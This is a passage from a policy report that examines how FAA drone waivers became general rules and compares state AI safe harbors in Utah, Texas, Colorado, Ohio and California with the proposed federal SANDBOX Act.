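The rule lets pilots fly drones of up to 0.55 pounds over people if the blades cannot cut skin. A drone in the second category must cause less injury when it hits someone than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds of energy, the energy of an 11-pound weight that has fallen one foot. The third category raises the limit to 25 foot-pounds, but its drones may not fly over open-air crowds and generally may not hover over people outside a restricted site. After critics said the proposal ignored reliability, the FAA added a fourth category for drones with an airworthiness certificate.

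For the two middle categories, companies and standards groups can design their own tests. The FAA must accept a test before anyone uses it, and the company then declares that its drone passed. The public rule sets the maximum harm, and industry works out how to measure it. This condition is much more specific than a duty to follow best practice, because an outsider can check the result against a number.

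A regulator evidently does not need thousands of waivers to write a detailed rule. It can use physical tests instead when the danger is simple enough to measure, such as the danger from a falling object.

### Flying out of sight

A drone that inspects 50 miles of power line or delivers parcels across a city cannot stay within its operator's view. To get a waiver for such a flight, the operator has to show the FAA how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft.

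*Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the methods the FAA had approved. Most waivers rely on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position and drone operators receive the signal. It works well at a range of several miles, but gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without it. Some drone operators therefore add microphones, cameras or ground radar, but each has weaknesses. For instance, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and cameras can misidentify birds as aircraft.

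With most of this technology, a person receives the warning and steers the drone away. But GAO met with one company that had FAA approval for a system that can detect an aircraft by its broadcast or sound and avoid it without a person's help. The safety of that flight depends on software recognising a danger and choosing the right response, as it does in a driverless car. The FAA's experience with such systems is therefore more relevant to AI than what it learned from warning lights.

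The FAA may not waive the line-of-sight rule for a delivery company that carries other people's property for payment, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. DroneLife reports that the FAA has approved advanced flights through regulatory exemptions and air carrier certificates as well as waivers.

The number of waivers has grown quickly. DroneLife, citing an inspector general's audit, reported 190 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight by October 2024. GAO counted more than 1,000 by December 2025. The two counts may not cover exactly the same waivers, but so large an increase suggests that the FAA had found a way to process similar requests faster.

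Standard terms probably helped turn waiver conditions into general rules, because an agency that attaches the same terms to many waivers has already drafted part of a general rule. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver Number 107W-2026-01878* (2026), which permits flying closer to clouds than Part 107 allows, contains a set of "Common Special Provisions". One of them makes a named person responsible to the FAA for the safety of the flights.

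It is harder to say how long applicants wait. When the FAA created the waiver process in 2016, it said only that the time would depend on the complexity of the request. The Flight Safety Foundation's *DOT Inspector General Reviewing FAA Drone Waiver Process* (2017) reports that the inspector general was worried enough about prolonged delays to begin an audit within a year. The growing number of approvals doesn't show whether the industry is right that the process is slow, because a waiver counts as one approval whether it takes a week or a year.

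### The Part 108 proposal

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. Congress had required the proposal by September 2024 and a final rule within 16 months of the proposal's publication, which makes the deadline 7 December 2026. Four days before that deadline, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final version since 10 July. Until the rule is final, operators need waivers or exemptions.

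The proposal keeps the main condition from the waivers. Every drone flying out of sight would have to be able to detect and avoid other aircraft and broadcast its identity. Its operator would have to know its location and altitude throughout the flight and keep records of them. Applicants would no longer have to persuade the FAA to lift the line-of-sight rule for each type of flight.

Part 107 requires drones to give way to all other aircraft. The proposal would instead require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to give way to a drone in some places, but not near airports or heliports, in busy controlled airspace, or over the most densely populated areas.

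The change would shift part of the responsibility for avoiding collisions from the drone operator to the glider pilot or crop duster. An industry advisory committee recommended something similar in 2022. The FAA told GAO that the committee had not accounted for low-altitude aircraft that lack the equipment, or for police and military aircraft that may switch it off. A pilot also cannot give way to a small drone without seeing it. Pilots' organisations had already objected to the proposal on safety grounds, and in January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this question.

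The FAA hopes that cheap portable transmitters will let more pilots broadcast their position and keep their right of way. Early tests had mixed results. The aircraft's structure and the transmitter's placement and angle in the cockpit all weakened the signal, and these losses could compound. If the final rule relies on these devices, its safety will depend partly on equipment that the FAA has not yet approved for general use.

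The FAA also expects industry to manage much of the traffic between drones. In North Texas, delivery companies agreed to a common technical standard so that their systems could share flight plans and keep the drones apart. The FAA concluded from this trial that industry could "effectively self govern many aspects" of the system. Under this approach, industry standards set some of the details that individual permissions would otherwise cover. Companies can update a standard faster than the FAA can amend a regulation, but pilots and residents may have less influence over standards.

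The trial is useful evidence that competitors can coordinate to avoid collisions between their drones, which would hurt each of them. It is weaker evidence that they will protect people who don't take part in the system, such as a helicopter pilot.

Drone industry officials describe Part 108 as a starting point for flying at commercial scale and expect to need further changes, according to Aviation Week's *Waypoint*. The final text may differ from the proposal, particularly on right of way. Judging fairly what the FAA codified will require comparing the final text with the terms of the waivers.

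### How the FAA used its waiver data

In 2016, the FAA promised to learn from its waivers. It planned to record which rules people most often asked it to waive and which safety measures worked best. It would then compare the conditions it had imposed with accident reports and inspectors' observations, and use the results to write better rules. Utah's officials hope to do something very similar with AI agreements.

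Auditors later found that the FAA lacked much of what it needed for this. GAO's *Drones* recommended that the agency set up a formal process for learning from its drone programmes. In January 2024, more than seven years after its promise, the FAA replied that it was still developing the process, which would cover reviews of Part 107 waivers.

The FAA's trial programmes had similar problems. The agency ran a pilot programme with state and local partners until October 2020. Poor planning, data requirements and the agency's organisation held it back, according to an inspector general's audit described by HSToday. The FAA then started a programme called BEYOND, which aimed to let operators fly under general rules instead of waivers.

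BEYOND recorded 70,563 flights in its first phase, which ended in 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. But Mary Scott Nabers' *FAA plots course to integrate advanced drone technology into air network* reports that the inspector general recommended the FAA put all its data on flights beyond the pilot's sight into one searchable database. Without one, staff would find it hard to notice the same failure occurring under several operators.

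Even with perfect records, 70,563 flights would be too few to measure the collision rate well. If no drone had hit another aircraft on those flights, the true rate could still be as high as one collision in about 23,500 flights. At that rate, a delivery network making 10,000 flights a day would have a collision every two or three days. To show that the rate is far lower, the FAA needs records of near misses and tests of how reliably each system detects other aircraft.

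The second phase of BEYOND runs until 2029 and will study drone flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). The FAA will therefore still be gathering evidence about these harder flights for years after the Part 108 deadline.

These audits suggest that the FAA learned less from its waivers than it could have, though they do not show that the night rule was unsafe. The FAA learned what applicants wanted and which conditions they could accept, and it knew that nobody had reported an accident. But it could not easily calculate how risky the flights were or which conditions had made them safer.

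### What carries over to AI software

The FAA had three advantages in turning waivers into rules. First, it regulates aviation safety nationwide, so it received every application and could replace all the waivers with one rule. AI prescribing falls under state licensing boards as well as federal drug law. Utah could turn the terms of its pilot programs into rules, but they would not bind a company in Nevada, and each state would see only a small share of the applications.

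The FAA also received thousands of similar requests. A light visible from three miles serves the same purpose on any drone. But Utah's four prescription pilots cover different drugs and patients. When Legion's software reaches 98 percent agreement with physicians on psychiatric refills, the state learns little about whether 98 percent is the right requirement for blood thinners. The company may also have changed the software by the time the state writes a rule. The FAA took five years to write a general rule for night flights, and an AI product could go through dozens of versions in that time.

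The third advantage was the ban on flying at night without a waiver. Applicants had to tell the FAA how they planned to do it safely, so the agency learned about night flying before it became common. Software that renews prescriptions faces a similar legal barrier, but a chatbot that offers emotional support may not, so a legislature that wants to regulate it has to get its information another way.

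Some conditions on AI products could still become general rules fairly easily. A 24-hour deadline for reporting serious harm, a duty to tell patients they are dealing with AI, and a requirement to log each decision make sense for many kinds of medical software. As with the drone warning light, an inspector can check them without knowing how the software works. Performance thresholds are harder to generalise and would probably have to vary with the task.

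The most useful warning for AI regulators is that the FAA relied on the safety record of flights with two people watching, then allowed flights with one. A state would make the same mistake if it cited a year of safe prescriptions checked by physicians as proof that the software could work without them. To justify removing the physicians, it would need evidence of how often they had caught a serious error, and results from a limited period in which they reviewed each prescription only after it was issued.

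## Do safe harbors in state AI laws set safety standards?

State safe harbors for AI have set few safety standards in practice so far. The most detailed one is in Utah's law on mental health chatbots, but the state has not published how many companies use it. Texas has a safe harbor in force, but it requires little of companies. Colorado repealed its safe harbor before it took effect, and California appears to have dropped the legal protection from a bill that became law in September 2026.

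A company can ignore a safe harbor and keep selling its product, whereas a drone operator needed a waiver to fly at night. The safety terms therefore affect a company only if it wants the protection enough to meet them.

### How a voluntary shield can become the expected standard

Suppose the state with no law on elevator inspection offers companies a defense against lawsuits over faulty certificates. To qualify, a company must have a licensed inspector recheck one in 20 elevators. Once a company qualifies, its insurer may charge it less, because the company will probably win more of its cases. Building owners may start to require the same rechecks in their contracts. If a rival skips the rechecks and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyer can ask why the rival ignored a precaution that its competitors found practical.

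American courts already treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but not as conclusive proof. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though radios were not yet standard equipment on tugs. A court could therefore expect a precaution that many companies had not adopted, and a list in a safe harbor would be an obvious place to find one.

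Companies won't try to qualify for a safe harbor if they have little liability to fear. The yearly value of a safe harbor is roughly the chance of a claim that year, multiplied by the cost of a claim and the share of claims the safe harbor would defeat. If qualifying costs $100,000 a year, a claim costs $2 million and the safe harbor would defeat half of all claims, a company saves money only if it expects more than one claim every ten years.

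A safe harbor can also fail because its terms are too vague for a company to know whether it qualifies, or because it covers claims that nobody brings.

| Safe harbor | What it protects against | Who checks the company before a dispute | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, cybersecurity (2018) | Lawsuits over data breaches | Nobody, unless the chosen framework requires an audit | In force |
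| Utah, mental health chatbots (2025) | State action for licensing violations | The state rejects incomplete filings | In force |
| Texas, AI in general (2025) | State action under the same law | Nobody | In force |
| Colorado, high-risk AI (2024) | State action under the same law | Nobody | Repealed before it took effect |
| California, early versions of S.B. 813 | Civil lawsuits | A private certifier | Signed, apparently without the protection |

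### Ohio's cybersecurity law as the precedent

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which took effect in November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defense in data breach lawsuits if they have a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. One such framework comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary technical guidance. Smaller companies can have simpler programmes, and companies generally have a year to conform when a framework changes.

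The legislature pointed to existing frameworks to avoid writing technical rules that would soon be out of date. But the frameworks leave many choices to the company, and the phrase "reasonably conforms" leaves more. To use the defense, a company must prove in court that its programme was good enough, which may take expert witnesses and months of work. Even if the defense succeeds, the company may still bear most of the cost of the case.

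The legislature also tried to stop the safe harbor from becoming a general standard by declaring that the act does not create a minimum level of cybersecurity or make companies liable for failing to meet its terms. A victim's lawyer in Ohio would therefore find it harder to argue that a company was careless simply because it had not qualified. This reassures small companies, but it weakens one of the main ways a voluntary safe harbor could influence companies that never sought it.

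In 2021 Utah and Connecticut passed laws modelled on Ohio's, and Iowa did so in 2023, although Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages, which courts add to punish serious misconduct. The spread of these laws shows that the design is politically attractive, but it isn't evidence of fewer breaches. A rise in the use of NIST's cybersecurity framework after 2018 would also be weak evidence of the law's effect, because the framework dates from 2014 and many companies were already using it. Comparing companies in Ohio with similar ones in neighbouring states before and after the law would give better evidence, but no such comparison seems to be available.

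### The ElizaChat agreement

Utah's chatbot safe harbor grew out of work that also produced the state's first regulatory mitigation agreement. The AI office announced the agreement, with ElizaChat, in December 2024. Schools can offer the company's app to teenagers who want to talk about relationships, emotions and personal goals. ElizaChat had designed the app to avoid providing therapy, which requires a licence, but Boyd said in KUER's *Utah's AI office laid out mental health best practices* (2025) that the company still worried the chatbot might accidentally "go outside of the box".

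The state agreed to give ElizaChat 30 days to fix the problem if this happened. In return, the company promised to share data and follow a safety plan. It had to refer severe cases to trusted adults and connect users with a therapist if the app strayed into a conversation that only a therapist could legally lead, according to TechBuzz News (2024). Consumer protection law still applied in full.

The ElizaChat app was to start with trusted testers, including Utah's AI office, and then expand gradually. The Utah Department of Commerce's *ElizaChat* describes a phased launch in school districts with parental consent, limits on topics, and regular reports to the state on safety and outcomes. The state wants to learn how well the app identifies teenagers at risk and how reliably it refers them to a person.

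The 30-day period gave up little protection if the app only occasionally drifted into therapy, since the company still had to help the user involved. It would matter more if the same fault affected hundreds of teenagers before the company fixed it. The duty to escalate severe cases is the more important condition, and its value depends on how many of those cases the app recognises. If 50 students in a district told the app about suicidal thoughts and it recognised 90 percent of these cases, it would fail to bring five students to an adult's attention. The state's public description of the pilot sets no minimum recognition rate.

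### From the agreement to H.B. 452

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* credits the ElizaChat agreement and the office's discussions with experts and companies with helping to shape H.B. 452, the state's chatbot law. That makes the law a partial example of codification. But the governor signed it in March 2025, less than four months after the state announced the agreement, so legislators could hardly have learned much from the pilot's results by then. They probably learned more from the negotiation of the agreement, in which the state had to work out what a chatbot company feared and what it would accept.

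The Utah Office of AI Policy had drafted its proposals by the end of 2024. According to its slides for legislators, the *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), about 5 percent of Utah therapists reported that AI had harmed a client. The office proposed a safe harbor for companies whose chatbots do work close to a therapist's. To qualify, a company would have to follow clinical best practices, monitor bad outcomes, undergo a third-party safety audit and keep humans overseeing the chatbot "until safety is established". It would then be protected from charges of unlicensed practice and from some negligence claims.

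The legislature passed a version that requires less of companies than the original proposal and gives them less protection. H.B. 452 does not require human oversight during an initial period, and it lets a company audit itself. It protects the company only from licensing charges, so injured users can still sue. The original proposal would have limited those lawsuits, and without that protection companies lost a strong reason to accept an outside audit.

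The statute also left out several of ElizaChat's conditions. A company that wants the defense does not have to share data with the state, report regularly on outcomes or expand in stages. Those terms had let officials see how the product performed. Like the FAA's rule for night flights, the general law kept many of the safety practices but dropped some of the checking that came with them.

### What every chatbot supplier must do

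Some requirements in H.B. 452, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), are mandatory. A supplier of a mental health chatbot may not sell a user's health information or anything the user types, and may share either only in limited circumstances. The supplier must label advertisements clearly and may not use a conversation to decide what to advertise, except to promote the chatbot itself. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, whenever a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever a user asks.

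The state's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation. Users cannot sue under these provisions, according to MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation.

These duties are specific, and anyone who opens the app can check some of them, but they mostly concern privacy and honesty. Only the voluntary part of the law addresses whether the chatbot gives good advice and what it does when a user is suicidal.

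### The policy that earns the defense

A supplier can use the affirmative defense if it has written a safety policy, put it into practice and filed it with the state. It must also keep records of the AI models underlying its chatbot, the training data, its handling of users' information, and its continuing work on accuracy and safety. It must have been following every requirement of its policy at the time of the alleged violation.

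The policy must explain the chatbot's purposes, abilities and limits, and describe 15 kinds of procedure, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| What the policy must cover | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to AI, what it can do and how to use it safely | By using the chatbot |
| A way for users to report harmful conversations | By using the chatbot |
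| An immediate response to an acute risk of physical harm | By running test conversations, although the law sets no response time |
| Licensed therapists' involvement, and development in line with clinical best practice | By reading company records, although the law sets no minimum involvement |
| Tests before release and regularly afterwards | By reading the results and judging whether the tests were realistic |
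| Foreseeable harms, and steps to assess, prevent and respond to them | By asking an expert whether the company missed an obvious harm |
| Regular, objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy | By reading the reviews, which the company's own staff may write |
| Compliance with consumer protection law and federal health privacy rules, even if the latter would not otherwise apply | By inspecting the company's systems against detailed existing rules |
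| Measures against discrimination, and priority for users' safety over engagement and profit | With difficulty, because the law does not define what counts as putting safety first |

This is a good list of topics, and a company that took all of them seriously would probably have a safer chatbot than one that started without a plan. It is less useful as a standard, because a company could cover every item whether it consulted one therapist for an afternoon or employed ten.

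Requiring a company to obey its whole policy may discourage ambitious promises. Suppose one company promises that a human will contact a suicidal user within five minutes, while another promises to respond "promptly". If both take eight minutes, the first has broken its policy and may lose the defense, while the second can argue that it kept its word. A careful lawyer would advise the first company to write a vaguer policy. A response deadline in the statute would have prevented this.

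### No greater risk than a therapist

The most demanding item on the list requires a supplier to describe how it tests the chatbot to ensure that its output "poses no greater risk to a user" than therapy with a licensed therapist would. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours new technology, told MultiState that this was one of his favourite provisions in any legislation. He objects that policymakers often expect perfection from AI, such as driverless cars that never crash, and he thinks this standard is fairer.

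The Utah test's comparison with therapists is sensible in principle. It allows for mistakes, since therapists also make them, but requires a company to do at least as well. It is also stricter than it may look, because many chatbot users are not choosing between a chatbot and a therapist. They may be unable to afford therapy or may want to talk at three in the morning. A chatbot more dangerous than a good therapist would fail the test even if it left these users better off than having nobody to talk to.

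This is hard to measure. A company would need to know how often therapy harms people, and the law does not give a figure or define which harms count. Suppose the agreed rate were one serious harm for every 1,000 people in therapy. The company would have to follow about 3,000 users without finding a serious harm to be 95 percent confident that its chatbot's rate was no higher. A chatbot exactly as safe as a therapist would probably cause about three serious harms among those users, so it would fail this test.

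The law also requires testing before public release, when a company has few real users to follow. In practice, the company would have to rely on simulated conversations, with therapists judging the chatbot's replies. Such tests can show whether the chatbot misses an obvious suicide threat. They reveal much less about harms that develop over months, such as a user growing dependent on the chatbot and no longer seeing friends.

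The provision therefore sets a clear goal but no clear threshold for meeting it. KUER reported it as a flat requirement that an AI product "cannot pose a greater risk" than a human therapist. But under H.B. 452, a supplier that never seeks the defense has no such duty. Coverage like KUER's may still lead companies and the public to treat a voluntary term as the normal standard, which is one way a safe harbor can have influence even if no one uses it.

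### Filing without approval

A company files its policy with Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, the same agency that might otherwise accuse it of practising without a licence. The division's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) sets a $400 fee and requires the company to certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the policy meets the legal requirements. The division denies incomplete applications. The company can choose whether to name the therapists who worked on the policy and list their licence numbers.

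Neither the form nor the statute requires officials to test the chatbot or approve the policy. On the form, the supplier acknowledges that it might not qualify for the defense if its policy proves inadequate. The first serious check could therefore come after someone has accused the supplier of a violation. Later revisions matter because the chatbot may change after the supplier files. The statute makes submitting them optional, but the form requires the supplier to do so promptly.

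The filings are public records, apart from protected parts, so researchers could request them and compare the promises, which is an advantage over private agreements. But it's unclear how many filings there are so far. The Utah Department of Commerce announced in *Mental Health Chatbot* that suppliers could file from 7 May 2025, but the announcement gives no number or list of filings, and no count appears to be public. There also appears to be no public case in which a supplier has used the defense.

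### Why a company might not file

Wilson Sonsini's *Utah Enacts Mental Health Chatbot Law* (2025), a law firm's advice to clients, shows how a safe harbor's influence can spread through professional advisers. It advises companies to ensure that their chatbots make the compulsory disclosures, but only to "consider" developing and filing a policy. Companies will probably respond in roughly that way, taking notice of the legal protection but weighing it against the cost of the policy.

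A company whose chatbot only offers general encouragement may benefit little from the defense. The state would first have to argue that the chatbot was practising therapy, and the AI office found that chatbots used for emotional support fell outside the rules for therapists. The defense does not protect against a user's negligence claim or a fine for misusing data. It also does not stop the licensing division from bringing a case, so a company with a fully compliant policy could still have to pay lawyers to prove it.

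Filing may even create a new risk, because the supplier has to certify that its product is a "mental health chatbot". The law defines that term partly by whether a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can provide therapy or help treat a mental health condition. A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot would probably prefer to argue that its product falls outside the definition. If it files, it gives up much of that argument and makes it easier for the state to enforce the compulsory rules against it.

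The defense is most attractive to a company that openly wants to offer something close to therapy, because it faces a real risk of licensing charges and has already accepted the label. There may be few such companies, but they make some of the products that most need clinical testing. Even if only a few companies have filed, the safe harbor could still be useful if those companies are among them.

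Utah has another AI safe harbor with a much simpler test. A 2025 law, S.B. 226, protects suppliers that clearly disclose that they use AI, either at the start of an interaction or throughout it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company can meet this requirement with one line of text, and any user can see whether it has. Disclosure is far more likely than the chatbot policy to become common practice, but it requires much less of companies.

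### The frameworks in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado tried Ohio's method of relying on outside frameworks. NIST published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The supplement suggests just over 200 actions, such as testing a system for dangerous outputs and planning for incidents, but it does not specify an acceptable error rate.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few intentional uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system in order to encourage suicide or violence or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot fix.

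A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation itself through complaints, testing, following state guidelines, or an internal review while it substantially complies with NIST's supplement or another recognised framework. A company that finds a problem through ordinary testing therefore does not need to follow a framework. The law gives every company 60 days to correct a violation after the attorney general points it out.

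The safe harbor probably adds little to safety because the state would have to prove that a company set out to build a system that encourages suicide, and few companies do. A company that negligently releases a dangerous chatbot lacks the required intent, so it faces no liability under this law and the law gives it no reason to adopt NIST's framework. It might still adopt the framework because customers ask for it or it fears lawsuits under other laws.

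Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave companies a much better reason to follow an AI risk framework. It required them to use reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions such as hiring and lending, so a careless company could break the law without intending to. To use the affirmative defense, a company had to find and correct its violation and otherwise comply with both NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an equivalent. Outside auditors can certify compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. Of the state AI laws that rely on frameworks, Colorado's came closest to making them the expected practice.

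Colorado's safe harbor never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a legal challenge continued. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, weeks before the original law was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Some companies may have adopted NIST's framework in the two years they spent preparing, but no court or regulator ever had to decide what complying with it meant.

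Colorado's replacement for its AI Act deals mainly with transparency, records and consumers' rights when automated tools influence important decisions about them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date in November.

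Colorado's attorney general has offered businesses informal protection by saying the office would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the new rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise does not bind the state and gives no examples of what it covers. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months to comply, or else a written policy that lets them correct mistakes.

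The complaint about certainty is fair, but the more serious problem for the public is that a company does not have to do anything to benefit from the attorney general's restraint. If the state wrote the policy into its rules, it could reserve the protection for companies that had tested their systems and recorded the results. The Chamber's proposal would protect businesses more reliably without necessarily requiring them to test their systems or keep records.

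### California's private certifiers

Under the original version of California's S.B. 813, private organisations would certify AI systems, and a certified developer would have a legal presumption in its favour if sued over harm the system had caused, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. An analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813* (2026), names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source.

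The design had two advantages over Utah's. Someone outside the company would have examined the product before any dispute, and protection from injury lawsuits is worth far more to most developers than protection from licensing charges.

The risk was that certifiers would compete for customers by being lenient. If four of five certifiers required six months of testing, the fifth could win business by requiring six weeks. The state would have to watch certifiers closely enough to notice lax testing. If it failed to, the presumption would make it harder for an injured person to win a case against a developer that had passed a poor test.

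The governor signed S.B. 813 on 9 September 2026. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes a law that sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations and mentions no protection from lawsuits, so the legal presumption seems to have been removed. A companion law, A.B. 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers, which check whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires.

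OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Companies that could face different audits in several states have reason to worry about this, though a shared standard may take years.

California has therefore kept the outside auditors but apparently dropped the reward for using them. Developers may have less reason to seek verification, but people harmed by AI keep their full right to sue. If the register produces competent auditors, a later law could require their approval before a company receives any legal protection. Utah could also accept their reports in place of the internal reviews that its chatbot law now allows.

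### States that chose binding rules

Most states that have acted on chatbots have simply imposed duties. Twelve states, not including Utah, now have laws on "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing conversations with users, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws differ in detail, but their shared aims are to disclose that the user is talking to AI, protect minors, respond to crises and prevent chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

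Other states have gone further than Utah. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board compares Utah's law with Nevada's ban on AI mental health care and an Illinois law meant to ensure that licensed professionals provide therapy. A ban gives users the most protection from bad chatbots, but it also prevents people who cannot find a therapist from using a good one.

Binding rules apply even to companies that would never volunteer. A chatbot company with few assets and no fear of a licensing charge can ignore Utah's list, but if a crisis protocol is compulsory, the company must write one or risk a penalty. Binding rules tend to require less, though, and none of the four themes Tobey and colleagues identify is as demanding as Utah's comparison with a therapist.

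The two approaches may reinforce each other. A company that operates nationally will soon need a crisis protocol for other states, so it will have done part of the work for Utah's defense. More companies might then file in Utah, but the number of filings would overstate the safe harbor's influence, because other states' laws would have required some of the same practices anyway.

The Utah Office of AI Policy is still working on the wider question of liability, which its *Policy Work* lists on the 2026 agenda. The office aims for a rule that places responsibility "where the real decision was made". If the legislature makes developers more clearly liable for harm, a safe harbor will be more valuable to them, and the state could then ask for the outside audit and early human oversight that it left out of H.B. 452.

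## Who should hold the power to waive rules?

The agency that enforces a safety rule usually knows best what the rule prevents, but it may be too slow or too cautious to waive it. The SANDBOX Act, a bill before the US Senate, would let a White House office overrule the agency. The EU's AI Act gives regulators no general power to waive its requirements. Texas grants a waiver only if the responsible agency agrees.

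| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | EU AI Act | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants relief | The agency, or the White House science office on appeal | Nobody can grant a general waiver, but a national authority supervises the test | The state's Department of Information Resources |
| Who can block it | In the end, the White House science office | The supervising authority | The department or any responsible agency |
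| What stays in force | Statutes, rules the waiver does not name, and consumers' right to sue for actual damages | The Act's requirements and liability for damage | The bans in the state's AI law, and all federal law |
| How long it lasts | Two years, renewable up to ten | A limited period set for each project | Up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause |

### How the SANDBOX Act would work

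Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would let a company ask the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, for relief from federal rules while it tests or sells an AI product. The company could seek relief from almost any agency rule, including one that Congress had ordered the agency to write. It would have to name each rule, describe the foreseeable risks of lifting it and explain how it would reduce them.

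OSTP would send the application to the responsible agency within 14 days. The agency would then have 90 days to decide and could ask for 30 more. It would weigh the benefits, including new jobs and the company's own efficiency, against the risks of harm to health and safety, physical damage to a consumer's property or assets, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. Discrimination and loss of privacy are not on the list, although some cases might count as unfair practices.

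If the agency missed its deadline, OSTP's director would presume it had no objection, and could then go ahead. This favours applicants when an agency is short of staff. Suppose an agency has ten reviewers, and each application takes one reviewer 15 working days. Even with the extra 30 days, they would finish fewer than 60 applications. If 100 companies applied at once, more than 40 would reach the deadline without a decision.

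A missed deadline could also weaken a waiver's conditions. Before a waiver takes effect, the company must sign an agreement with the director and the head of the agency, setting out how it will reduce the risks the agency identified in its written decision. If the agency never writes a decision, the agreement has no list of risks to address. The agency's head might refuse to sign, but the bill does not make clear whether that would stop the waiver.

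An agency that refused an application would have to explain what could go wrong and how likely it was. The company could then appeal to the director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the company had answered the agency's concerns, and could approve the waiver if it had.

The director could also apply for a waiver without a company's request. If the agency refused, the director would decide whether their own arguments had overcome the refusal. Any company could then apply to use the waiver. This would be fairer to competitors than a deal with one company, but it could suspend a rule for a whole industry without the public comment normally required to repeal one.

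### Up to ten years of relief

A waiver would last two years, and a company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. (The twelve years that Nabil gives as the maximum is the life of the whole programme.) The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement and could not put that right.

In a two-year term, the company would report on risks, incidents and benefits three times, after about 40 days, 13 months and 23 months, whereas Zoox has to report to NHTSA every month. The company would also have to report harm to a consumer within 72 hours of the incident. This deadline is strict for software whose mistakes take time to appear, because a company that discovered an injury after a week would already have missed it.

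The bill would let OSTP demand a company's records but would not give that power to the agency whose rule OSTP had waived. The director could revoke a waiver only if the company broke its agreement, and only after giving it at least 30 days to correct the problem. California's DMV, by contrast, suspended Cruise's permits immediately. If an AI product started injuring people while its maker kept to the agreement, OSTP would need a clause in that agreement allowing it to stop the test.

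Consumers could still sue for actual damages, and the company would have to warn them on a public website that the product was a test and might not work as intended. But negligence might be harder to prove if the government had excused the company from the rule that defined safe practice.

### From temporary waivers to permanent repeal

Each year after 1 May, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because companies had operated safely without them. The same message would name any other rule the director wanted repealed "for any reason". Congress could then approve some or all of the recommended changes in a single resolution. A House committee would have ten legislative days to consider the resolution, and the full House would debate it for two hours. The bill does not limit Senate debate once the Senate has taken up the resolution, so a minority of senators could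 probably block it.

This procedure could extend the waiver to everyone without extending its conditions. For example, ten companies might safely test elevator software without a licensed inspector, under agreements that limit each to 500 elevators and require it to report every missed fault. Congress could cite their record and repeal the federal inspection rule. The limits and reporting requirements would then end with the agreements, unless Congress wrote them into an amended rule instead. The FAA made a milder version of this mistake when it dropped the observer requirement from its rule on night drone flights.

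### The case for overruling an agency

Cruz argues that existing rules hold back useful products and that his bill would still protect the public. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he said, according to IAPP's *US senator aims to advance US AI leadership*, adding that anything illegal without AI would remain illegal with it. This is true of rules the waiver does not cover, but a waiver lets the company do something that a rule would otherwise forbid.

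The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites as precedents Utah's sandbox for all industries, which began in 2021, and the financial sandboxes in more than fifty countries. These precedents show that sandboxes are popular, but they only weakly support letting a White House office overrule a regulator. In Britain, for example, the FCA decides whether to relax its own rules.

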